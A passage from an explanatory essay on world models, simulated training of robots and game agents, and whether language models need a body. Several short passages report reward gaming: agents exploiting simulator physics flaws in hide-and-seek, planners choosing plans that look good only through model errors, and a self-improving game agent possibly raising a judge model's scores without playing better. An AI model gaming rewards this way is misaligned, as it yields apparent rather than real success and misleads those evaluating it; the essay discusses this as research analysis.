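Dreamer, an algorithm that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed from 2019 onward, works this way. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) tested it on real robots. While a robot moves, a computer trains a world model on everything the robot has recorded so far. The model compresses each moment's sensor readings, such as images and joint angles, into a list of numbers called a latent state. It learns to predict the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state and the action.

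The policy trains only on imagined sequences, each starting from a moment the robot recorded. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. The model doesn't have to generate images at each step, so one graphics card can run about 16,000 sequences at once.

Sixteen steps are not many. For a walking robot that acts 20 times a second, they cover 0.8 seconds. A second network, the critic, therefore estimates how much reward will follow any given state. Dreamer combines the two sources by working backwards from the end of each imagined sequence:

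Vₜ = rₜ + g · [(1 − m) · vₜ₊₁ + m · Vₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the imagined reward, vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and V is the training target. At the last step, V is the critic's estimate. If m is 0, the target uses one imagined reward and the critic's estimate for everything after it. If m is 1, it uses every imagined reward up to the end of the sequence. So m determines how much training relies on the world model's longer predictions.

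Training the policy never changes the world model. If it did, the program could raise the imagined reward by making the predictions more optimistic, without improving the policy.

Wu and colleagues used the same settings on four robots, with no physics engine and no demonstrations:

| Robot | Task | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, four-legged | Roll over, stand up and walk | 1 hour | Walks at the target speed |
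| UR5 arm | Move three balls between two bins | 8 hours | 2.5 objects a minute |
| XArm, a cheaper arm | Move a soft object between two bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute |
| Sphero Ollie, on wheels | Drive to a fixed spot using a camera overhead | 2 hours | Drives there and stays close |

The A1 started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up 20 minutes later, and was walking after about an hour. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and within ten more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning method with the same amount of experience learned to roll over but not to stand.

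Kumar's team had trained the same type of robot on about 139 days of simulated walking, some 3,300 times as much experience as DayDreamer's robot had. But Kumar's robot crossed sand, mud and stairs, while DayDreamer's learned to walk forward in a small space, with a person intervening whenever it reached the end. DayDreamer's walking result also comes from a single training run. The paper shows that a world model can greatly reduce the real experience a robot needs to learn a simple skill, but not that an hour in the real world can replace months in a physics engine.

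On the two arms, reinforcement learning methods without a world model learned only to pick up an object and drop it back into the same bin, while Dreamer was nearly as fast as people steering the arm. On the wheeled robot, a method without a world model did about as well as Dreamer. Imagination therefore seems to help most when rewards are rare and experience is hard to collect.

The soft object that the XArm handled would have been hard to simulate with a physics engine, especially since the researchers had tied it to the gripper with string. The arm learned to use the string to pull the object out of corners. All of its training had taken place after sunset, however, and its performance collapsed when strong light fell across the scene at sunrise. It recovered after about five more hours of training, because the world model could now learn from recordings made in sunlight.

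### Practice without the real game

DayDreamer's robots kept adding new experience to their world models. Researchers have also asked whether an agent can learn a long task from old recordings alone. The usual test is collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a version of Dreamer that was the first program to do this from scratch without human data, but it practised by playing the game rather than learning from recordings.

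Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft without practising in the game itself. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of people playing, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside that model. Over 1,000 hour-long test games, it found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before diamonds, in 29%. A policy that copied the same players, built on a pretrained network for images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%.

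Finding diamonds in seven of 1,000 games is poor for a player, but it is significant for the method because none of the agents that only copied people found any. The agent did have help from labels in the recordings for 20 intermediate tasks, such as obtaining particular items, and from a fixed list of which task to do next during the test.

Two details of the training address the problem that Ha and Schmidhuber found. When training the policy, the team gave extra weight to clips in which a player completed a task. It did not do this for the world model, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict success too readily. During imagined practice, a penalty kept the policy close to what people had done in the recordings, where the model's predictions were most reliable. The penalty probably prevents many exploits, but it also makes it harder for the agent to discover anything people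 never tried.

The team also had people play inside the world model, where they completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed only five in the best earlier model the team tested, partly because that model would add large structures the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, so something out of view for longer may look different when the player turns back.

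Most videos come with no record of button presses or motor commands. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained a model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but gave it the actions for only 100 of them. By one measure of picture accuracy, those 100 hours of actions gave 85% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. The model learned most of what it knew about Minecraft by watching, and needed relatively few examples to connect actions with their effects.

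Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, covers a much wider range of worlds. The user types a description, and the model generates a world to move through. According to the NeurIPS keynote *Genie 3* (2025), it runs at 24 frames a second, stays consistent for minutes, and lets the user change the world with further text, for example to explore a what-if scenario. Researchers have begun to train agents in such worlds. Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 offers only camera movements and a single "interact" button, and that models of this kind still struggle with the precise physics of objects. Genie 3 is therefore better suited to training agents to navigate than to grasp objects.

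### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Dreamer uses its world model to train a policy in advance. An agent can also search through its model when it has to act, which is closer to what Craik described. Assran, Bardes and colleagues did this with a robot arm at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the network predict a compressed description of the missing parts instead of the pixels. This was meant to help it learn where a thrown ball will go without having to predict the exact position of every leaf behind it. They then kept this network fixed and trained a second one to predict how the description will change after a given movement of a robot arm. The second network was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering robot arms in other laboratories.

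To give the arm a task, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The program then works like this:

1. Draw 800 possible movements at random.
2. For each one, predict the description of what the camera would show afterwards, and measure how far it is from the description of the goal.
3. Keep the best movements, draw 800 new ones close to them, and repeat. There are ten rounds in all.
4. Carry out the chosen movement, take a new camera picture, and start again from step 1.

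The team tried this on arms in two laboratories, neither of which had contributed to the recordings. The arm always reached a target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. The team ran 20 trials for each task and object, so these rates are rough. Octo, a policy trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements, placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%.

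The world model could also learn from failed attempts. A recording of an arm missing a cup accurately shows what that movement does, even though it is a bad example to imitate.

The system still needed a lot of help from people. For the placing tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, or nearly five minutes for the 18 movements of a placing task. With a model that predicts full video, planning took four minutes per movement, and the arm never placed either object.

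### Predicting video and actions together

The other way to use a video model is to have it produce the action itself. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) took a video generator trained on internet video and trained it further on about 500 hours of people steering a two-armed robot through chores in homes, shops and offices. Given an instruction and recent camera images, the resulting model, DreamZero, generates the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the robot movements that would produce what the video shows.

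DreamZero predicts a single future and carries it out, rather than trying out alternatives as V-JEPA 2 does. The prediction serves as the plan, and nothing tests it before the robot moves. This saves time, and with many optimisations and two very powerful processors, the model can produce a new plan about seven times a second.

The team compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models, networks pretrained on images and text, then trained to output robot actions. On ten tasks absent from its training data, such as untying shoelaces and ironing, DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress, a measure that includes partial credit, compared with 16.3% for the best rival. On a different robot arm, DreamZero fully completed 22.5% of unfamiliar tasks, while the two rivals completed 12.5% and 7.5%.

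Most of the failures began in the video, where DreamZero predicted a wrong movement that the robot then carried out. A larger video model raised progress on simple tasks from 21% to 50%. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing the unfamiliar tasks, without any record of motor commands, raised progress on nine of them from 38% to 54%. This gain is promising but only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

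It is still unclear whether predicting video is the best route. In their essay *具身智能的“大平行理论”会成真吗？*, the investors Xia and Wong (2026) report that the robotics company Physical Intelligence had bet that world models would generalise much better than its vision-language-action model. They did at first, but the vision-language-action model caught up as the company gave it more data. If so, part of DreamZero's lead may come from needing less robot data, and that part might shrink with a larger dataset.

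A video model can also learn robot skills from a physics engine. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, trained one on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as lifting a banana and opening a drawer. Without any real demonstrations, it succeeded in 14 of 40 trials on a real arm. A different kind of policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded in 10 of 40. The simulation-trained model was built on a video model that had already learned from ordinary video, so the simulated demonstrations were not its only source of knowledge.

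### When predictions feed on predictions

Errors compound in all of these systems because each prediction starts from the last one. A world model is trained on real states, and a predicted state differs slightly from all of them, so the second prediction tends to be worse than the first. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing a serious mistake, such as a cup that disappears, the chance of completing 16 steps without one is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, and the chance of completing 200 is about 13%.

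The simulation lemma limits the harm from a model's errors only for a fixed policy. A planner that searches for the best predicted result may choose a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong, and a longer search gives it more chances to do so.

The simplest remedy is to imagine only a short way ahead, starting from a real state each time. MBPO, a 2019 method that the online introduction *Dyna* lists among Dyna's successors, does this, and so does Dreamer, which imagines 16 steps. These methods need another way to account for the more distant future. Dreamer uses its critic, which can also be wrong.

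Replanning also helps. V-JEPA 2 takes a new picture after every movement, and DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real ones once the robot has moved, so mistakes in one plan do not carry over into the next. The same feedback let Jakobi's gantry robot correct its course. But replanning doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, for instance by predicting a firm grip when the fingers are just short of the cup.

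Designers can also make the model more tolerant of its own errors. Assran and colleagues trained theirs partly on two-step predictions, in which the second step continues from the model's own output. Hafner and colleagues added a little noise to the past frames their model receives, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in the frames it generated.

Only fresh real data can correct what the model has learned. If a policy exploits a flaw in the model, running that policy in the real world records what actually happens, and the next round of training can remove the flaw. In Ha and Schmidhuber's work, one attempt to extinguish a fireball in the actual game would have shown that it doesn't work. But collecting such data on a robot involves the wear and danger that simulation was supposed to avoid.

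### A simulator made of recordings

World models answer part of Brooks's complaint about simulators. They learn from recordings, so nobody has to know in advance that carpet fibres push a wheel sideways. If the fibres do, the effect will appear in the recordings. The XArm's world model included the behaviour of a soft object on a string, and no one had to write equations for the object or the string.

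But a world model's accuracy depends on the range of situations in its recordings, as the XArm's trouble at sunrise shows, and on the kind of sensor used. A video may show a cup slipping out of a gripper, but it doesn't show how hard the fingers were squeezing. A million hours of video therefore contain much less information about contact forces than one might expect, and contact was already what physics engines simulated worst. DreamZero's designers say that it struggles with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

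A designer can set the friction in a physics engine to a value that no real floor has, or simulate a broken motor, and the equations still produce a result. A world model can also make predictions for these cases, but they are unreliable when the conditions differ greatly from those in its recordings, and they may look just as convincing as good predictions.

V-JEPA 2 could not have planned movements without data from real robots, which counts against the idea that simulation can replace physical experience entirely. But the data came from robots that people steered in other laboratories, not from the arms that used the model. A robot can therefore learn from the physical experience of other robots. If it meets an object or a situation for which there are no useful recordings, it has to make the first one itself.

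## Agents raised in games and virtual worlds, 2017 to 2026

Most of the simulated practice described so far produced a single skill, such as walking or turning a block, and is evidence for claim (a). Supporting claim (b), that general intelligence can arise without physical contact with the world, requires agents that practise in simulated worlds and then do well at tasks they have never practised. From 2017 onward, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI used games to work towards such agents.

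### AlphaZero and exact rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and which side is likely to win. The program searches ahead from the promising moves, picks one, and later trains the network on how the game went. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero was still stronger, so its advantage came from evaluating positions better.

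AlphaZero is a general method of learning rather than an agent with general abilities. DeepMind used the same network design, or architecture, for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game, and the one that had learned chess could not play Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as surprising that one architecture can play all three games, because the conventional approach had been to write a different kind of program for each.

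Its simulator was also perfect. The rules of chess describe the game completely, so a program that applies them always computes the correct next position. In terms of the simulation lemma, the error e is 0, and a strategy wins as often in real games as in practice games against the same opponents. Chess also provides a clear result at the end of each game and, in self-play, an opponent who is always at the right level. No one has a complete list of rules for a kitchen, and folding a shirt provides neither a clear result nor a well-matched opponent.

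### Hide-and-seek

A physical world can have opponents in it too. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams into a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders got a reward of 1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers got the opposite. The hiders also had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but after an initial stage of running and chasing, the agents learned to use them:

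| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter out of boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

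Each strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the game kept getting harder without anyone designing harder levels. The researchers had expected the progression to end when the hiders locked away the ramps. The progression also depended on variety. All these strategies appeared when the walls, box shapes and starting positions were random, but the progression stopped after two stages in a fixed arena with no walls and one agent on each side.

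Agents could ride boxes because of a flaw in the simulation. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the program allowed this even when the agent was not touching the floor. An agent on top of a box could therefore grab the box and push itself along, taking the box with it. According to Packt Hub, OpenAI also reported that some hiders exploited the contact physics to remove the ramps from the arena, and that some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Riding a box is as good a move in this game as building a shelter, but a real robot standing on a box could not move it this way.

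The simulation also made tool use easier. The agents were spheres that received the positions of visible objects as numbers and picked things up with a single on/off command, so they learned what a ramp is useful for without learning how to hold one.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere by training them further on five new tasks in the same kind of arena. They compared them with agents that started from nothing and agents that had only practised exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, such as locking boxes in a hidden order. On a task that required building a shelter around a post, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from nothing, although they had built millions of shelters. OpenAI wrote that the agents clearly had the skill of moving objects precisely,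 but could not use it in another context without a lot more training. Agents from the earliest stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from the last stage.

### XLand

DeepMind trained its agents on a huge number of different games instead of one. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built a system called XLand that generates each task from three parts:

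- a landscape of floors and ramps, with objects such as yellow spheres and black cubes lying around;
- a goal for each player, made up of simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding";
- the other players, whose goals may conflict with the agent's.

XLand can generate more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, but they are less varied than that sounds, because they all use the same four shapes, three colours and handful of relations. In each game, the agent receives a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or staying out of an opponent's sight. It sees the world through a simulated camera and has two minutes to play.

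Many of the generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The training program therefore has both the agent and a player that moves at random try each candidate task ten times. It keeps the task only if the agent seldom scores highly, the agent nearly always beats the random player, and the random player does badly. As the agent improves, the tasks that pass this test get harder. Lee and colleagues had chosen terrain for ANYmal in much the same way.

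The team set aside 1,678 combinations of landscape and game for the main test and kept anything too similar out of training. Pairing these combinations with various other players produced 11,746 tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and the team found that the rest were impossible even for a person. This is a low bar, because the agent only had to satisfy the goal for a single moment. On 42 handwritten tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, the agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 steps out of 900.

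The most important result for general ability came from further training. The team gave the agent 30 minutes of practice on each of a selection of the handwritten tasks, and its average score rose from 39% of the maximum to 77%. A new agent given the same practice reached about 9% and never scored on most of the tasks. Broad practice had made new tasks much quicker to learn, while hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek had hardly helped.

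### Learning new rules during the test

DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, could learn a new task without further training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, adds rules to XLand that change what objects do. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment to discover them.

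AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. Training therefore favours agents that use early attempts to find out how the world works and later ones to use what they have learned. During the test, the network stays fixed, so the agent holds everything it learns about the task in its memory. RMA had used a similar idea to let a walking robot adjust to its load from half a second of movement, whereas AdA had to work out the rules of a small world.

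The team trained AdA on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion and tested it on 1,000 new ones from the same generator. On more than 80% of them, it scored higher when it had more attempts, and the second attempt usually helped most. On 30 handwritten tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. The human players complained of lag, so comparing how quickly they and AdA improved is more reliable than comparing their scores.

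The claim that AdA adapts "as quickly as humans" also leaves out its training, which lasted 100 billion steps. At AdA's rate of 7.5 steps a second, that is more than 400 years of play. People also have a lifetime of preparation, but not in a simulated world where coloured spheres turn into cubes.

### SIMA 2

XLand's designers tested their agents in worlds they had built themselves. Commercial video games are a harder test, because other people designed them for other purposes. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays such games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. The team calls it "embodied" because it controls a character in a 3D world, but it has no physical body.

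SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, further trained on recordings of people playing games and then by reinforcement learning in those games. The team tested it in two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, managed two. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something next to it, whereas SIMA 2 could find a campfire and navigate unfamiliar menus.

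These were hard tests. People who knew video games but had never played these two succeeded on their first try in about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching that level, but warns against reading much into the comparison, because people were more likely to run out of time and the agent was more likely to explore badly. ASKA is the better test because it only came out in 2024, while Gemini had almost certainly learned a great deal about Minecraft from the internet.

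This ability came partly from simulated worlds and partly from Gemini. Without the game training, a small version of Gemini succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the games used for training, and a larger one in 7.0%. But SIMA 1 had trained on much the same games without a pretrained language model, and it coped badly with new ones. SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and other improvements, so Gemini may not account for the whole difference, but it clearly accounts for some of it. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one, and it is unlikely to have learned about tomatoes by playing.

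Practice in virtual worlds made Gemini somewhat worse at reasoning. SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test. This doesn't support the idea that intelligence grows out of acting in a world, which might lead one to expect the practice to improve reasoning. But it is only weak evidence against the idea, because this kind of forgetting is common when a model trains on something new.

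SIMA 2 could also improve without copying human players. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks with a pass mark of 50, it passed fewer than a quarter at first. After several rounds of training it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. An agent trained on a model's scores may learn to raise them without playing better, so a separate test is stronger evidence. When people gave the instructions, an agent that had improved itself this way got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

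The team repeated this in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and afterwards did better on most tasks in natural landscapes as well. These tasks mainly involved finding the way to something. The team hopes that such skills will eventually transfer to robots, but did not test this.

### Could a simulated world evolve intelligence?

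All these worlds are tiny compared with the real one. There is an argument that a large and detailed enough simulation would have no such limit:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence, and evolution is a physical process.
2. A computer can, in principle, simulate any physical process as accurately as necessary.
3. So a sufficiently detailed simulated world could produce creatures that behave as intelligently as people do.

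The second premise is a fairly plausible assumption. Small errors in the simulation would soon lead to different weather and different animals, but it wouldn't have to repeat the Earth's history, because intelligence seems very unlikely to have depended on one exact sequence of events. Searle would deny that the simulated creatures understood anything. Even if he is right, they could still solve problems, since the quality of a chess move doesn't depend on who or what finds it.

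If the argument works, general intelligence doesn't strictly require physical contact with the world. A body could still matter, because the simulated creatures would have simulated bodies and would have to use them to find food and avoid predators. Brooks could accept the argument and still advise researchers to start with perception and movement.

The argument also ignores cost. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, estimates the energy needed to evolve an AI with human abilities as

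E = g · p · e

where g is the number of generations, p is the size of the population, and e is the energy it takes to simulate and test one creature. He starts from a roundworm with 302 neurons. Simulating a robot with a network of that size takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what the living worm uses. A creature with as many connections as a human brain might need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times more. Winfield allows for longer tests as well and puts e at 0.1 exajoules, or 10¹⁷ joules. At the top of his range, that would pay for about 15 months of simulated life.

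He then multiplies by a million to cover all the generations, individuals, competing species and failed runs. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

Every number here is very uncertain. A million creatures is only a thousand generations of a thousand, which is little for evolution, and Winfield calls the figure very optimistic. But the estimate also assumes every creature has a human-sized brain, although most of our ancestors had much smaller brains or none. If computers used a thousandth of the energy, the total would fall to about ten weeks of human energy use. The estimate is a good reason not to expect intelligence to evolve in a simulator by brute force any time soon, but it doesn't establish a permanent barrier.

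The usual reply is that a simulation can leave out most of the detail. Winfield considers this reply when discussing the idea that our own universe is a simulation, and answers that we find more detail whenever we look more closely. That is a fair answer about a universe that physicists study, but an agent learning to plan or use tools doesn't need subatomic particles. Researchers can also replace blind evolution with faster learning methods, as AdA's did. Winfield's experience of writing simulators supports leaving out detail too, since he finds that each extra 1% of accuracy takes far more than 1% extra effort.

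### Outside the training worlds

Jakobi could leave most of the detail out of his simulations because he knew what his robots needed for one task. Nobody has a list of what general intelligence needs, and the XLand agents give some idea of what happens when the designers leave something out.

Every training landscape had a way up to the higher floors. In one handwritten test, the team put the target on a higher floor and provided no ramp. The agent threw objects around until one end of a slab landed on the upper floor, froze the slab there with a gadget, and walked up it. The solution was new, though throwing things around may just be what the agent did when it was stuck. In another test, the target was across a chasm. The agent fell in and stayed there, because no training landscape had contained a place it couldn't get out of. It also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row.

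AdA similarly could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped AdA a great deal on some tasks but could not make up for what its training lacked.

Simulation alone has produced agents that can handle new combinations of familiar things, learn hidden rules within minutes, and occasionally improvise. This is a real kind of generality, but it extended only slightly beyond the worlds the designers had built. SIMA 2 went further, into games by other designers, but it used recordings of human players and a language model trained on human writing.

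One way to rely less on designers is to let the worlds vary without limit. The computer scientist Jeff Clune suggested in 2019 that agents should learn in a "Darwin-complete" space, one that includes every possible kind of environment, and that a neural network might generate it. The SIMA team believes that Genie has achieved this, but that claim seems too strong because Genie offers few actions and still doesn't simulate the precise physics of objects reliably.

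## Language models and general ability without a body, 2020 to 2026

SIMA 2 coped with unfamiliar games partly because Google had built it on Gemini, a language model that had learned from human writing before it controlled any character. Such models changed the dispute over whether intelligence needs a body. When Brooks and Etzioni argued about robots and software in the early 1990s, neither could point to a machine with general abilities. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. It had no body or senses and had learned only from text.

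### Proofs and coffee mugs

By late 2026, the best language models were doing research mathematics. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports that they solved some of the field's hardest problems that year (*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. A model can work on those equations without physical experience of liquids or gases because people wrote the equations down long ago.

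Kelly and colleagues studied what such models still get wrong. They wrote questions that people find easy, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then built groups of four similar questions around them, for a total of 544 questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word.

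The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered every question in a group correctly across repeated tries for 86% of the groups. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures, and the questions were already known to be difficult for models, so the test doesn't show how often models fail at ordinary tasks. It also contains only 16 questions about common sense and basic physics. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

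This is roughly the pattern Moravec described in 1988, with reasoning easier for machines than seeing, although the best models now see fairly well. It is not good evidence that they need a body, since people can count mugs in a photograph without moving or touching anything. Someone who thinks a body is necessary could reply that people first learned to see by moving around. That may be true, but the models also differ from people in many other ways, so we can't tell from these tests whether they do worse because they never learned by moving.

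### Colours learned from text

Harnad's dictionary argument implies that a system that has learned only from words can't connect them to things. The review *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes a way to test this by comparing the concepts of a model trained only on text with those of a system that has senses. If there is no measurable difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for those concepts.

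Colour is a good test case because people often write about colours, but text itself has none. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied three models trained only on text, including Google's BERT. Their human data covered 330 colour chips, each named by 51 people. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. To get data from the models, the researchers put colour words into simple sentences that called an object red or violet, for example, and recorded the long list of numbers each model used to represent the colour word.

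They compared the two sides in two ways:

- They took the 18 most common colour words and measured how similar each pair was in the model and in the colour space. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.24 for BERT, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers shuffled the colours.
- They fitted a linear formula that turns the model's numbers into a position in the colour space, and tested it on chips they had left out of the fitting. For BERT, the formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did when they gave the chips the wrong colours.

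So the model had learned something about how colours relate to each other. Violet was close to purple and pink in both the model and the colour space, and far from olive and grey. But fastText, a much simpler program that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, did nearly as well, with 0.23 and 72 points, so much of the colour structure must be present in which words people use together.

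The experiment shows less about Harnad's question than it may seem to, because the researchers needed colour measurements from outside the model to fit their formula. Without those measurements, we can learn from the model's numbers that violet is more like purple than like olive, but not which things in a room are violet. A system that had to find a violet cup would still need a camera and some examples connecting the camera's readings with the word.

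Ma and Narayanan cite a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models form linear representations of space and time. Knowing where cities lie relative to each other is useful for planning a trip, but it is very different from knowing how far to open a gripper.

### How much of a flower is its smell?

A larger experiment went beyond colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of four models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. The ratings covered 18 properties in three groups:

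- Seven were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is.
- Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a thing by smelling or touching it.
- Five were motor, such as how much people experience it through actions of the hand and arm.

The models got almost the same instructions as the people. At first they responded to the sensory and motor questions by saying they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

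People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so the researchers used agreement between individual people as the standard. For each model and property, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of property | All four models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
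| Not sensory or motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The totals support the paper's title, because the models matched people much less often on the senses and movement. But all six sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4. For sight, touch, and actions of the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with each other. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the other three models' failures may reflect the limits of early language models more than the limits of what language can teach.

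Xu and colleagues think that images explain much of GPT-4's advantage. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most on properties closely related to vision. How closely a property related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, but only 26% between PaLM and Gemini. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that handles only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that images may not have been essential.

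These ratings measure what a model has learned about people's experience. Someone born without a sense of smell could probably work out that "flower" should get a high rating for smell and "justice" a low one. Xu and colleagues mention research in which people with little or no sight from birth represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. A model could therefore score well without having anything like a sensation, and one that scores badly might not need a body to improve.

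Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the motor ratings were worst. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or motor concepts may depend on having moved. Damage to the brain's motor areas also impairs the processing of action words, which supports the second explanation. If the first is right, more writing about movement should narrow the gap, even for a model that never moves.

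Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and motor ratings of about 2,400 English words. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Another version, trained only on Dutch sensory ratings, reached 0.58 on the English words. Its match with people on movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35, although it had received no ratings of movement.

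Most of the gap therefore closed without any sensors or motors. But a version trained on questions and answers about sensory properties, instead of numerical ratings, improved only slightly at giving ratings. Knowledge of what a flower is like should help with both tasks, so some of the improvement in the version trained on ratings may have come from practice at giving them.

Tests that don't rely on ratings can avoid this problem. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapts psychology experiments on people to test whether models that handle pictures respond to features that a sentence implies but doesn't state, such as the colour red in a sentence about slicing a ripe tomato. The models were sensitive to some implied features, including colour. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) concludes that models also differ from people in how they anchor the meaning of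 abstract concepts. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such models mainly as a tool for psychology, because they can help separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses.

### The case for a body

Some researchers accept that language models are impressive and still think that general intelligence needs a body. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that learns and reasons at least as well as people across diverse tasks and environments. They have three main arguments:

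1. Plans have to be physically possible. A system that plans a route for a robot needs to know about headroom and how much weight a floor can carry, and an abstract planner won't know all such constraints.
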